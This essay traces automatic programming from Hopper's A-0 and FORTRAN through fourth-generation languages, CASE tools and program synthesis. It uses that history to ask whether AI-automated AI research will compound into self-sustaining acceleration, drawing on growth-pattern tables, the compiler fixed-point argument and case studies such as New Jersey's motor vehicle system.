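# What past automatic programming waves suggest about automated AI research feedback loops

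## What is automatic programming, and when would it compound?

In automatic programming, a machine writes a program from a higher-level description of what the program should do. People have worked on this since the first electronic computers, and more than once they have expected it to take over most software writing. In the 2020s, large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code, began to do much of that writing. By May 2026, the AI company Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers also use Claude to help build its next version.

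Some observers see this as the early stages of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see it as about as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025. Whether that comparison holds depends on what the earlier tools did and why their gains stopped where they did.

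### What counts as automatic

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. For the task of putting names in alphabetical order, a *specification* states what must come out (the same names, in order) and leaves the method open. A program in an ordinary programming language supplies a method: compare each name with the next, swap them if they are out of order, and repeat until a full pass through the list needs no swaps. The processor can run only machine code, which consists of much smaller steps, such as copying a number from one place in memory to another. A *compiler* is a program that translates code written in the programming language into machine code.

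Someone therefore has to turn the specification into a method, and then the method into machine code. In the 1940s people did both by hand. Alan Turing, planning an early computer in 1945, thought the work need never become drudgery, because anything "quite mechanical" could be given to the machine. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) quotes this remark as the start of the ambition to automate programming.

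In the 1950s the mechanical part was the translation into machine code. John Backus of IBM led the work on FORTRAN, and the 1957 paper on it was titled *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*. It described what Samanta's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* calls "essentially, compilation". Hardly anyone would call that automatic programming now, because using a compiler is an ordinary part of programming.

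The next target was the design of algorithms. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, from the Californian institute SRI, observed that assemblers (simple translators that came before compilers), compilers and optimizers had automated some of the programmer's tasks, but programmers still had to design the algorithms. It seemed "inevitable" to the SRI researchers that this chore would be automated too. In the strict formal version of their field, program synthesis, the task is to find a program whose output satisfies a given specification for every possible input. Later tools started from other descriptions of what was wanted, such as a diagram, a test that scores candidate programs, or a request in plain English.

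According to *Automatic Programming*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Texas, "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice", so its meaning has shifted as practice changed. An engineer could therefore truthfully announce automatic programming in 1957 and again a generation later. Both times, people still had to do whatever the newest tool could not, and the announcement alone didn't show how much work that was.

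### Three different predictions

Enthusiasts for these tools have tended to run together three forecasts.

One claim is that programs will get cheaper. Speakers at a June 1956 symposium on programming methods in Washington shared the goal of producing instructions for less than a dollar a line, according to a paper from the meeting, *Production of Large Computer Programs* (Benington, 1956). Another claim is that programmers will become unnecessary, which does not follow from falling costs. If a tool halves the hours that a program takes and customers respond by ordering three times as many programs, programmers will have 50% more work.

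The remaining forecast is that better tools will build better tools, ever faster. It is the only one of the three about compounding, and it can be false even if the other two are true. A tool that wrote any payroll program a company could want, for free and without a programmer, would help payroll departments a great deal. But payroll programs don't help anyone design a better program-writing tool, so the next version would arrive no sooner. Progress compounds only if the tool's output helps make the next tool. This could continue for years with everybody still employed, if a team got faster with each tool it built.

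Even when the output goes back in, the result depends on the size of each successive gain. Suppose a team starts with an output of 100 and gets a new tool each round.

| Pattern | Gain in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 100%, then nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Fizzling | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 110 | 116 | 118 | 120 |
| Steady | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
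| Accelerating | 10%, 15%, 22%, 33% | 110 | 127 | 154 | 205 |

The one-off doubling leads for the first three rounds, so it would look most impressive to anyone judging by early results. Steady growth, which is ordinary exponential growth, does not overtake it until the eighth round. The fizzling series never gets past 122. After the first round, fizzling, steady and accelerating growth all stand at 110 and cannot be told apart. They differ in how the gains change from one round to the next, which takes several rounds to see.

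If the team also doubled its staff between rounds, the new staff might account for all of its gains of 10, 15 and 22 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore reserve the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. (Their formal condition depends on how strongly each improvement raises the rate of further improvement.) This is a high bar, since even stable growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has, they note, taken ever more research effort. They also allow for growth spurts, in which a loop accelerates for a while and then slows down as some input runs short.

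### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The classic case for runaway compounding comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that once the first such machine existed, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. (Some authors date the argument to 1964. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces Good's own note, which traces the text to talks in 1962 and 1963 and a final version in May 1964.)

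In this argument, an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

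Given the definition, Good's argument is hard to fault until it reaches the explosion. Its premises establish only that a machine would design better than its makers. An explosion also requires improvements to keep coming, and to come faster, which depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Good does not discuss this in the argument. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled the gap with an assumption that is open to doubt, the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

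Suppose each machine does design work 10 per cent faster than the one before, and the first redesign takes 12 months.

- If the next 10 per cent costs 20 per cent more work than the last, the second redesign takes 13.1 months and the third 14.3. Progress slows, although every machine is better than its predecessor.
- If it costs 10 per cent more work, each redesign takes 12 months for ever, and growth is steady.
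- If it costs only 5 per cent more, the redesigns take 12 months, 11.5, 10.9 and so on, and on paper infinitely many of them fit into 22 years.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as that last case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The infinity need not be taken literally. David Roodman, whose model of world output also goes to infinity in finite time, said in a passage Cunningham includes that it "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". Good's premises are compatible with all three cases, so choosing between them requires evidence about how fast ideas get harder to find.

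### The loop in AI research

Good's feedback loop starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, but the loop now running in AI companies started with much less capable models that could do small pieces of the work.

Toner and colleagues divide that work roughly by job title. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs, improve efficiency and assemble datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Models have mainly taken on engineering work. When an engineer asks for code, a model writes it, runs the experiment and investigates any problems. Models also produce training material for later models. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than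 one person could have built. Models also filter training data and grade solutions at a scale no human staff could match. Researchers use what works in the next training run. The company's own researchers then get the new model, often before its public release, and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic dates the stages of this handover from its own experience:

- 2021 to 2023: people write the code and documents themselves.
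- 2023 to 2025: chatbots produce short snippets, which people paste into their editors.
- 2025 to 2026: coding agents write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files.
- Mid-2026: agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.
- No date given: "closing the loop", when agents build and train models themselves.

By 30 November 2026, AI had taken on slightly more of the research loop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of that date describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

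So a feedback loop exists, and it seems to matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two. That does not settle which row of the table the loop belongs in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a growing AI share of the work does not demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a better component need not make the whole system better at research. Toner and colleagues describe two scenarios, an "explosion" and a "fizzle", that both begin with AI taking over a growing fraction of research. In the explosion, the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold and then a thousandfold. In the fizzle, automation also spreads, but the research yields too little per unit of input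 to keep capabilities rising, and they level off early.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, a term that causes a lot of confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it, meant a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. Most recent writers no longer use the term to mean one program rewriting its own code. The "self" is purely structural in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where AI helps with AI research and development, and the better AI that results helps more.

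People disagree about how strong the loop must be to deserve the name. A METR research note, which shares two authors with the *Economics* paper, finds three usages. Some people count any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, applies the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. By that standard, a compiler that helps someone write a better compiler also qualifies, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity might too. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute use the term to mean full automation, in which AI produces its own successor without needing a person. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has used the term in two senses, a "maximalist" one in which a system designs its successor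 by itself and a "prosaic" one in which the labs' productivity compounds.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that instead classifies self-improvement by whether the method of improvement itself improves. "Weak" self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, as in neural architecture search, where a program tries out designs for neural networks. "Strong" self-improvement increases the capability to improve, and according to the paper, no deployed system had convincingly achieved it by July 2026.

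Full automation and acceleration can easily occur without each other. The analyst Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first moment when machines can just barely keep a sector going without people, "painstakingly limping along". An AI company at that point could fully automate its research and make slower progress as a result. Conversely, people could keep choosing every research problem while the rest of the work sped up year after year. Cunningham and colleagues keep the term as a label for their subject but give it no technical meaning. They test for self-sustaining acceleration, which has the advantage that the same test can be applied to compilers.

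### The waves in order

- **1950s:** compilers translate programming languages such as FORTRAN into machine code.
- **Late 1950s onwards:** program synthesis searches for programs that meet a formal specification.
- **1970s to 1990s:** fourth-generation languages let users state the report, query or form they want, and generate the procedure.
- **Late 1970s to early 1980s:** Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, looks for new rules of thumb, including rules for finding rules.
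- **1980s to early 1990s:** CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools store designs, usually as diagrams, and generate code or documents from them.
- **Late 1980s and 1990s:** genetic programming breeds programs by mutation and recombination and keeps those that score best on a test.
- **2010s:** automated machine learning searches for model designs and training settings.
- **2020s:** large language models write code from plain-language requests, and later run it as agents.

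## What did compilers change, and why did the gain not compound?

Compilers were the most successful of the early waves. IBM shipped its first FORTRAN compiler in April 1957 for the 704, a large scientific computer. About eighteen months later, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for about sixty 704 installations. The gains from compilers also looked likely to compound, because a compiler is itself a program, and a tool that makes programs easier to write should make the next compiler easier to write.

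### Hopper's library

In the early 1950s each new problem needed "a unique beginning at square one" (Backus, 1976), and success depended on the programmer's private tricks. Meanwhile, the machines were getting faster. The wartime Mark I, on which the mathematician Grace Hopper learned to program, did three additions a second. The UNIVAC I did 3,000, and Hopper (1978) recalled in *Keynote Address* that it was "chewing up programs awful fast".

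To save time, programmers copied *subroutines* (ready-made pieces of program, such as one that computes a sine) by hand from one program into another. Each copy went to a new place in memory, so the programmer also had to add a number to every address in it. Programmers were "lousy adders" and no better at copying, and a B could easily become a 13. Computers do both jobs well, so Hopper wrote A-0 between October 1951 and May 1952. It took a list of "call words" from the programmer, fetched the matching subroutines from a library, adjusted their addresses and joined them into one program. A-0 did not translate a language, and Hopper later said that nobody would call it a compiler today.

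Hopper (1952) nevertheless made large claims for it in *The Education of a Computer*, writing that "the compiling routine is the programmer" and that, with a well-stocked library, programming would take hours instead of weeks. The paper also contains an argument for compounding. Every finished program could go into the library as a new subroutine, so later programs would need fewer and more powerful pieces, until perhaps seven or eight were enough to specify a whole job. Hopper planned a higher level of "type B" routines, which would derive new formulas for the compiling routines to assemble into programs, and expected types C and D to add further levels.

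Some of this did happen, with each new tool helping people build the next one. Hopper's group put a translator in front of A-0, which gave programmers a shorter notation, and named the result A-2. Harry Kahrimanian then used A-2 to develop a program that found the derivatives of formulas. The group later extended A-2 into a mathematical language.

But a library only helps to the extent that the next program needs what is in it. Nearly every scientific program needs a sine function, but very few need a particular jet-engine calculation. *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023) reports that government agencies tried the idea on a large scale in the 1990s, setting up repositories of free software components and encouraging engineers to use them, but "there were no takers". A detailed component rarely does exactly what a new program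 needs, and even when it does, it may not fit the program's structure. Reuse worked mainly where developers had planned for it across a family of similar products. People also probably write the most widely useful subroutines first, which would make the gains from Hopper's loop shrink as the library grows.

### What IBM promised

John Backus proposed the FORTRAN project to IBM in late 1953, when most programmers thought that no machine could write efficient code. They had some reason to think so, because earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) reports this slowdown and adds that enthusiasts had advertised some of these systems as having almost human understanding, when they actually did clerical tasks clumsily.

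The FORTRAN proposal, IBM (1954), offered easy coding and fast programs together, and said that the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It also worked out what this would be worth. Of every dollar that a customer spent on solving a typical problem by computer, very roughly:

- less than 25 cents paid people to analyse the problem and plan the program
- more than 25 cents paid people to code and debug it
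- 25 cents paid for computer time during debugging
- 25 cents paid for computer time to run the finished program.

A completely successful compiler would eliminate the cost of coding and debugging. On that basis, IBM promised to solve problems for "less than half the cost" and to nearly double the useful output of each machine. This was a big saving, but it was close to the maximum, because once coding and debugging cost nothing, a better compiler could only help by making the finished programs run faster.

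### What FORTRAN delivered

A FORTRAN programmer could write a formula for the root of a quadratic equation on a single line, much as it would appear in a textbook. The compiler translated that line into machine instructions. Where the formula used B/2 twice, the generated program computed it once.

Loops over tables of numbers were harder. The obvious way to find the entry in row I and column J requires a multiplication every time. When a program stepped through the table in order, a skilled programmer would instead add a fixed amount to the previous address. Backus's group wrote the compiler to detect such cases and were "often astonished" by the rearrangements it produced, many of which they would not have thought of themselves. Backus and Heising (1964) add that the generated programs were efficient as long as users wrote their loops with FORTRAN's DO statement.

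This work took 18 person-years. The group first told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and for more than two years it kept expecting to finish in another six months.

Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, describe an early job for which a programmer, after a one-day course, wrote 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, so the programmer studied it, found a mistake in one statement, rewrote that statement, and got the right answer. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues warn that a single case chosen by a system's makers is seldom much evidence of its usefulness.

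Backus's 1958 paper *Automatic Programming* (not the Texas teaching notes of the same name) later gave broader figures. Its cost comparison came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. George Ryckman, who supervised General Motors' research computers at the time, gave a customer's view (Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*).

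| Measure | FORTRAN compared with hand coding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions from each statement | 7 on average | *Automatic Programming* |
| Cost of each debugged instruction | About a quarter | *Automatic Programming* |
| Elapsed time for programming | Often a tenth | *Automatic Programming* |
| Running speed of the finished program | About the same | *Automatic Programming* |
| Coding effort, leaving out analysis of the problem | A fifth to a tenth | Ryckman |
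| Cost of a programming job, counting people and computer time | Two-fifths | Ryckman |

The savings look smaller when more of the job is counted. Ryckman's figures are a five- to tenfold saving for coding and a two-and-a-half-fold saving for the whole programming assignment. Backus put programming and debugging at half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem by the old methods. If FORTRAN cut that share to a quarter of its former cost and left the other costs unchanged, the total fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

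Debugging was the big disappointment, and Backus later called the group "hopelessly optimistic" about it. The original proposal had no special provision for finding errors in formulas, and the first release was weak at catching them. A missing parenthesis could produce the message "nonzero level reduction". Later versions gave better error messages, but the compiler could still only catch violations of FORTRAN's own rules. When a programmer writes a valid statement that specifies the wrong calculation, as in the 47-statement job, the compiler translates it faithfully. Hopper had made the same point about A-0. The subroutines and the routine that joined them were already tested, so the remaining risk was "major mistakes in logic".

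Ryckman also explains that much of the saving went into larger and more complex programs. After a while, nobody could compare costs directly, because nobody would have written the new programs by hand. He estimates that the computing workload at General Motors grew at least three times as fast as it would have without FORTRAN. This benefited an engineering company, but most of the extra programs computed things like structures and fluid flow and did nothing to produce a better compiler.

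### English for business users

FORTRAN suited people who thought in formulas, but most business users did not, so Hopper's group set out to design a language of English words for them. The group reviewed more than 500 data-processing programs and found that about 30 verbs covered what the programs did. The resulting language, FLOW-MATIC, strongly influenced COBOL, which a committee designed in 1959 and 1960.

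According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), everyone on the COBOL committee wanted to open up programming to more people. They asked for "maximal use of English" and for a language that suited beginners, even at some cost in power. Some people hoped managers would read the programs and perhaps write them. According to the essay, managers still do not write COBOL, but many people who had never thought of themselves as programmers ended up writing something.

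A sample program that Hopper's group wrote for its own managers suggests why using English words did not help more. Part of it reads "COMPARE PRODUCT #A WITH PRODUCT #B. IF GREATER, GO TO OPERATION 10". Anybody can read that, but it is still a step-by-step method, and somebody had to work out that the program should compare the two products and what it should do if the first was greater, equal or smaller.

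The compiler did not understand the English either. To show how general the technique was, the group replaced the English words with French and then German ones, and offered to run those programs too. To Hopper this was only a "substitution of bit patterns", but the managers were horrified because they thought it obvious that an American computer could not understand French or German. It took four months to reassure them that nobody would program it in anything but English.

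### A compiler that compiles itself

The closest early case of software improving itself is a compiler written in its own language. According to Backus, Corrado Böhm was the first to describe one, in 1954. Such a compiler needs another compiler only to get started.

Suppose a team writes a new compiler whose output runs twice as fast as the old compiler's. The new compiler is also a program, so it can speed itself up by compiling its own source code.

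1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, stage 1, applies all the new optimisations to whatever it compiles. But it is slow, because the old compiler produced it. Say it takes ten minutes to compile a large program.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code. The result, stage 2, does the same work as stage 1 but consists of better machine code, so it takes five minutes.
3. Stage 2 translates the source code once more. If the gain compounded, stage 3 would take two and a half minutes. It takes five, because stage 3 is the same program as stage 2.

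A compiler's output depends only on the source code it is given and its method of translation. Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source code, so they use the same method and differ only in speed. Given the same input, they produce the same output.

Let C(S) be the program that compiler C produces from source code S, and let C₀ be the old compiler. Then C₁ = C₀(S), C₂ = C₁(S) and C₃ = C₂(S). C₁ and C₂ always give the same output for the same input, so C₁(S) = C₂(S), which means C₂ = C₃. Every later pass also gives C₂. Mathematicians call this a *fixed point*, a value that an operation leaves unchanged. The earlier table of growth patterns lists this pattern as "one-off".

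Engineers rely on this to catch bugs. A standard full build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, runs the same three stages and then checks that stages 2 and 3 match, apart from incidental details such as time stamps. If they don't, the build fails, and the compiler probably has a bug.

To get another gain, somebody has to change the compiler's source code, for instance by adding a new optimisation. A faster compiler shortens the wait between writing a change and testing it. But in the 47-statement job, writing took four hours and compiling took six minutes, so a compiler ten times faster would have saved only about 2 per cent of the total time. The FORTRAN group spent most of its 18 person-years inventing and debugging methods of translation, and running an existing compiler faster does not produce new methods.

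Other programs can sometimes supply new optimisations. *Teach Your Computer to Program Itself* (Buontempo, 2021) mentions Souper, a tool that helps find small optimisations missing from LLVM, another widely used compiler system. These typically replace a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones. Such a tool can move a compiler off its fixed point because it adds something that was not in the compiler's source code. So the argument applies to a compiler that only recompiles itself, and does not rule out every loop in which software improves software.

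### Four per cent a year

People kept adding optimisations, but the results came slowly. According to Scott's *On Proebsting's Law*, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed in 1998 that compiler improvements double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year. The name *Proebsting's law* is a joke on the popular form of Moore's law, that hardware doubles computing speed every 18 months. At these rates, over 18 years hardware would make programs about 4,000 times faster, while compilers would make them twice as fast.

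The law is a rule of thumb, and it may slightly understate what compilers contributed. Some optimisations eventually move into the hardware, and their gains are then attributed to hardware, according to Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015). But correcting for this would have to change the figure enormously to make progress look like it was accelerating. A gain of 4 per cent a year is steady growth, and researchers had to keep working on compilers to get it, so it would not count as self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

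The gain may have failed to compound partly because the first FORTRAN compiler was already so good. Later compilers were not reliably better. In Backus's account, no other compiler matched the first one's handling of loops until the middle and late 1960s, and one of its successors, the original FORTRAN IV compiler, produced worse code than FORTRAN II.

Some parts of the job also had no room left for improvement. The 704 had only three index registers, small, fast stores that programs used to step through tables, so the compiler had to decide which values to keep in them. Sheldon Best devised a procedure for this in 1955 and 1956. For programs without branches or loops, his procedure used the same replacement rule that another researcher proved optimal in 1965.

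Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity than on optimisation, as quoted in a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022). FORTRAN's record is consistent with this suggestion, since its programs ran no faster than hand-coded ones and nearly all of its benefit came from saving people's time.

### The longer loop

In his 1958 paper, Backus described a wider loop between automatic programming and what people then called the mechanisation of thought. Automatic programming would make it possible to write the very large experimental programs that research on machine thinking would need. Progress in machine thinking would in turn improve automatic programming, so that users could ask for programs more briefly and get more efficient ones.

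The first half of this was already happening. Researchers at IBM were writing a program in FORTRAN to prove geometry theorems. They expected 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements to generate about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people who worked on such programs felt that writing them directly in machine code would have been virtually impossible.

Backus's loop has arguably closed, since language models now write a great deal of code and people built them with software written in high-level languages. The return half of the loop took much longer than the first, more than sixty years, and it needed an immense growth in computing power that compilers did not provide.

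### What was left to people

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas dismissed the term "automatic programming" as a euphemism. In a passage that Mohammadi and colleagues quote, he argued that it had only ever meant programming in a higher-level language than the ones programmers already had. He saw research on automatic programming as simply research on how to implement such languages.

Backus recalled that in 1954 many people used "automatic programming" for systems that only let them write short names in place of numerical codes and addresses. A new language can remove a given layer of translation only once, which helps explain why the gains came one at a time. For another gain of that kind, people have to think of another layer and build a compiler for it.

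But the word "euphemism" understates what the compilers did. They took over choosing machine instructions, laying out memory, calculating addresses and managing registers, and the best of them did this about as well as skilled programmers. People still had to decide which problem to solve, choose a method, write out its steps and work out why an answer was wrong.

Those remaining tasks limited how much the next compiler could save. If a problem costs $100 to solve and half of that goes on coding and debugging, a compiler that cuts that half by three quarters saves $37.50, bringing the total to $62.50. A second compiler that cuts the remaining coding and debugging cost by the same proportion saves only about $9, though it may well have been harder to design.

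## Why did describing a program not replace writing it?

People who used a compiler still had to write out a method step by step. If the machine could also work out the method, they would only have to describe the result they wanted. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, people tried three ways to achieve this. Software companies sold fourth-generation languages (4GLs), which generate the procedure for a requested report, query or form, and CASE tools, which generate code from design diagrams. Researchers in program synthesis tried to derive programs from specifications written in logic.

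### Asking for a report

Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, the manual for one 4GL, explains the idea with a report on salaries by department. The user concentrates on what the report should contain, while a COBOL programmer has to specify how to process the data. SQL, a database language that people still use everywhere, works in the same spirit. A request for the total salary in each department takes three lines:

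```
SELECT department, SUM(salary)
FROM employees
GROUP BY department
```

In a language like COBOL, somebody has to write the procedure. A common one goes like this:

1. Sort the employee records by department.
2. Read the first record. Remember its department, and start a running total with that person's salary.
3. Read the next record. If the department is the same, add the salary to the total.
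4. If the department is different, print the old department and its total. Then remember the new department and start its total with this person's salary.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the records run out.
6. Print the last department and its total.

A programmer who forgets step 6 gets a report that looks fine but has one department missing. An SQL user can't make that mistake, because the database system supplies the procedure. The system can also switch to a different procedure without anyone changing the query. For example, it can keep a separate running total for every department to avoid sorting.

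Some people concluded that programmers were becoming obsolete. In 1981 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, which formally launched the term "fourth-generation language", according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. That year a small British company released The Last One, a program that generated BASIC code from menu choices. Its creator meant it to be "the last human-produced program that needs to be written". By 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* was calling programming "a profession with no future" and quoting a specialist who said that the new tools halved development time.

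A halving would have been a real gain, but no bigger than FORTRAN's. *Fourth Generation Languages Update: Potential Unrealized*, a 1985 report by the consultancy INPUT, described the claims for 4GLs as "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

The label "fourth-generation language" (4GL) covered very different products, which caused part of the confusion. Schussel (1988) sorted them into five categories in *A Perspective on the Application of Fourth Generation Languages in Computer Software Development*. Query and reporting packages were very good for retrieving information from a database but unsuitable for updating it. Other 4GLs were COBOL replacements for people who already knew how to program. Martin's title fits the query and reporting packages much better than the COBOL replacements.

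Even for queries, leaving out the procedure did not always make writing them easier. Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, had people write queries in SQL and in TABLET, a more procedural but otherwise similar language. People wrote the difficult queries better in TABLET. One plausible reason is that a procedure lets people solve a hard problem one step at a time instead of having to get a whole description right at once.

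### Comparisons with COBOL

Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in COBOL and in two fourth-generation languages (4GLs), dBase III and PC/Focus. Both 4GL versions had less code than the COBOL version but performed clearly worse. The dBase III version took less time to develop than the COBOL version, but the PC/Focus version took more, despite having less code.

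This was a single case study, and it drew objections. Misra and Jalics had said that part of the application needed a roundabout solution in PC/Focus. In *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, Sheidler (1988), writing for PC/Focus's maker, Information Builders, answered with a version that took 31 lines in total. A vendor's employee knows the product better than most customers do. But if the short solution existed and two computer scientists missed it, then getting the promised savings from a 4GL took skill, much as programming does.

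Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the set-up of Misra and Jalics's experiment and the conclusion that fourth-generation languages (4GLs) offered no advantage. They replied that they had never suggested 4GLs were unnecessary. Their results fit the more modest view that the right language depends on the job. The US National Bureau of Standards (1986) had already published a guide to choosing between 4GLs and third-generation languages such as COBOL.

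### New Jersey's motor vehicle system

Slow programs matter little for a report that somebody runs once a month, but they mattered a great deal for the new computer system that New Jersey hired the accounting firm Price Waterhouse to build for its Division of Motor Vehicles in 1983. The state awarded the $6.5 million contract without asking for competing bids.

Price Waterhouse chose to write the system in IDEAL, a 4GL from Applied Data Research (ADR) of Princeton. The choice looked reasonable. More than 600 customers had installed IDEAL, according to ADR's testimony in the New Jersey Assembly's *Public Hearing before Assembly Law, Public Safety & Defense Committee* (1985), and the state's data centre had owned ADR products since February 1982.

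The new system went into service in ten stages between January and June 1985. It responded slowly and could not support as many terminals as the division needed. A backlog of 1.4 million transactions built up outside the database, and thousands of licences and registrations were late, according to Asbury Park Press' *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985). A driver's valid registration could differ from the record police saw on the computer. Overtime for the division's staff cost $160,000 a month. A senior state lawyer called IDEAL "grossly inadequate" for the job.

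The first sign of trouble came in October 1984, when about half of the programs were finished. Someone at a progress meeting mentioned that another IDEAL project, on a smaller computer, had run into problems at around 80 terminals. Price Waterhouse ran a stress test earlier than planned, with 40 terminals, then 70, 110 and about 150. In at least one test the system handled nearly as many transactions as the division expected. John Singel, the firm's technical adviser, told the legislators that this result had misled the team somewhat. IDEAL was much more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions, which was unusual. By January 1985, when the firm wrote to the state about alternatives, it had done nearly all the programming.

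The firm kept IDEAL, but about 20 of its staff began rewriting the heavy overnight programs in COBOL. Singel explained that in systems like this one about 10 per cent of the programs use 90 per cent of the machine's resources. Suppose 100 programs take 100 hours to run, and ten of them account for 90 of those hours. Making those ten run five times faster cuts the total to 28 hours, while doing the same for the other 90 programs only cuts it to 92. Singel thought some of the small programs might never need converting, because IDEAL programs were fairly easy to maintain and change.

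Joseph Farrelly of ADR recommended nearly the same mixture, with IDEAL for most of the system and COBOL for the busiest parts. He said ADR had given Price Waterhouse this advice in late September 1984. Singel said the only warning had been the October remark about terminals. Both companies had reputations to protect, so their agreement about the remedy is better evidence than either company's account of the warnings.

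Price Waterhouse was able to describe the division's work in IDEAL, but for the few programs that handled most of the load, people had to choose the procedure themselves again. FORTRAN had mostly avoided this problem because its programs ran fast enough.

Researchers had similar trouble with SETL, a language in which programmers could write operations on whole sets of data without deciding how the computer should store them. Rich and Waters (1992) report in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* that the SETL compiler was only moderately successful at producing efficient code. Programmers could tell it how to store a particular set, but the more they had left such details to SETL, the harder it was to work out what to recommend.

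### Drawing the design

Singel said that New Jersey's design work made up at least half of the job and was still valid after the move to COBOL. CASE tools were supposed to automate design too.

One example is USE.IT, from Higher Order Software in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company's 1986 press release, *Higher Order Releases USE.IT Enhancements for the IBM Product Line*, compares it to the tools engineers use to design and manufacture parts. A developer drew a specification on a graphics terminal, and USE.IT checked it for logical errors. Once the developer had corrected them all, USE.IT automatically built the program from the specification. The company said this eliminated the errors so common in manual design.

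That is a vendor's claim, and it depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a developer draws the process for renewing a driving licence. A tool can detect that the payment step needs an amount that no earlier step calculates, because that is a contradiction within the drawing. But if the law lets people over 70 renew for free and the developer doesn't know this, the drawing is still consistent, so the tool will miss the mistake and generate a program that charges them. The FORTRAN compiler couldn't detect this kind of mistake either.

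By the early 1990s 4GLs and CASE tools were in common use, but so was COBOL.

### Reading a program off a proof

In program synthesis, a specification typically has the form "for every permitted input, there is an output with the required property". Mathematicians call a proof of such a statement *constructive* if it also shows how to find the output. Rich and Waters explain that writing a program to meet a specification is formally equivalent to finding a constructive proof that the specification can be met. They cite a 1980 paper by Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger for this approach.

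Division with a remainder is a good example. The inputs are a whole number n, which is zero or more, and a whole number d, which is at least 1. The program has to find a quotient q and a remainder r, both whole numbers, such that

n = q × d + r, where r is at least 0 and less than d.

The following argument proves that q and r always exist:

1. If n is less than d, then q = 0 and r = n meet the requirement.
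2. If n is at least d, consider the smaller number n − d. Assume that the claim is true for all numbers smaller than n. Then there are numbers q′ and r′ such that n − d = q′ × d + r′, with r′ in the required range.
3. Add d to both sides, which gives n = (q′ + 1) × d + r′. So q = q′ + 1 and r = r′ meet the requirement for n.

This is a proof by induction. Step 1 proves the claim for the smallest numbers, and steps 2 and 3 extend it to larger and larger ones. The program follows directly from the proof. The two cases become an "if", the values chosen in each case become the results, and the assumption about smaller numbers becomes a point where the program calls itself.

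```
divide(n, d):
    if n < d: return (0, n)
    (q, r) = divide(n - d, d)
    return (q + 1, r)
```

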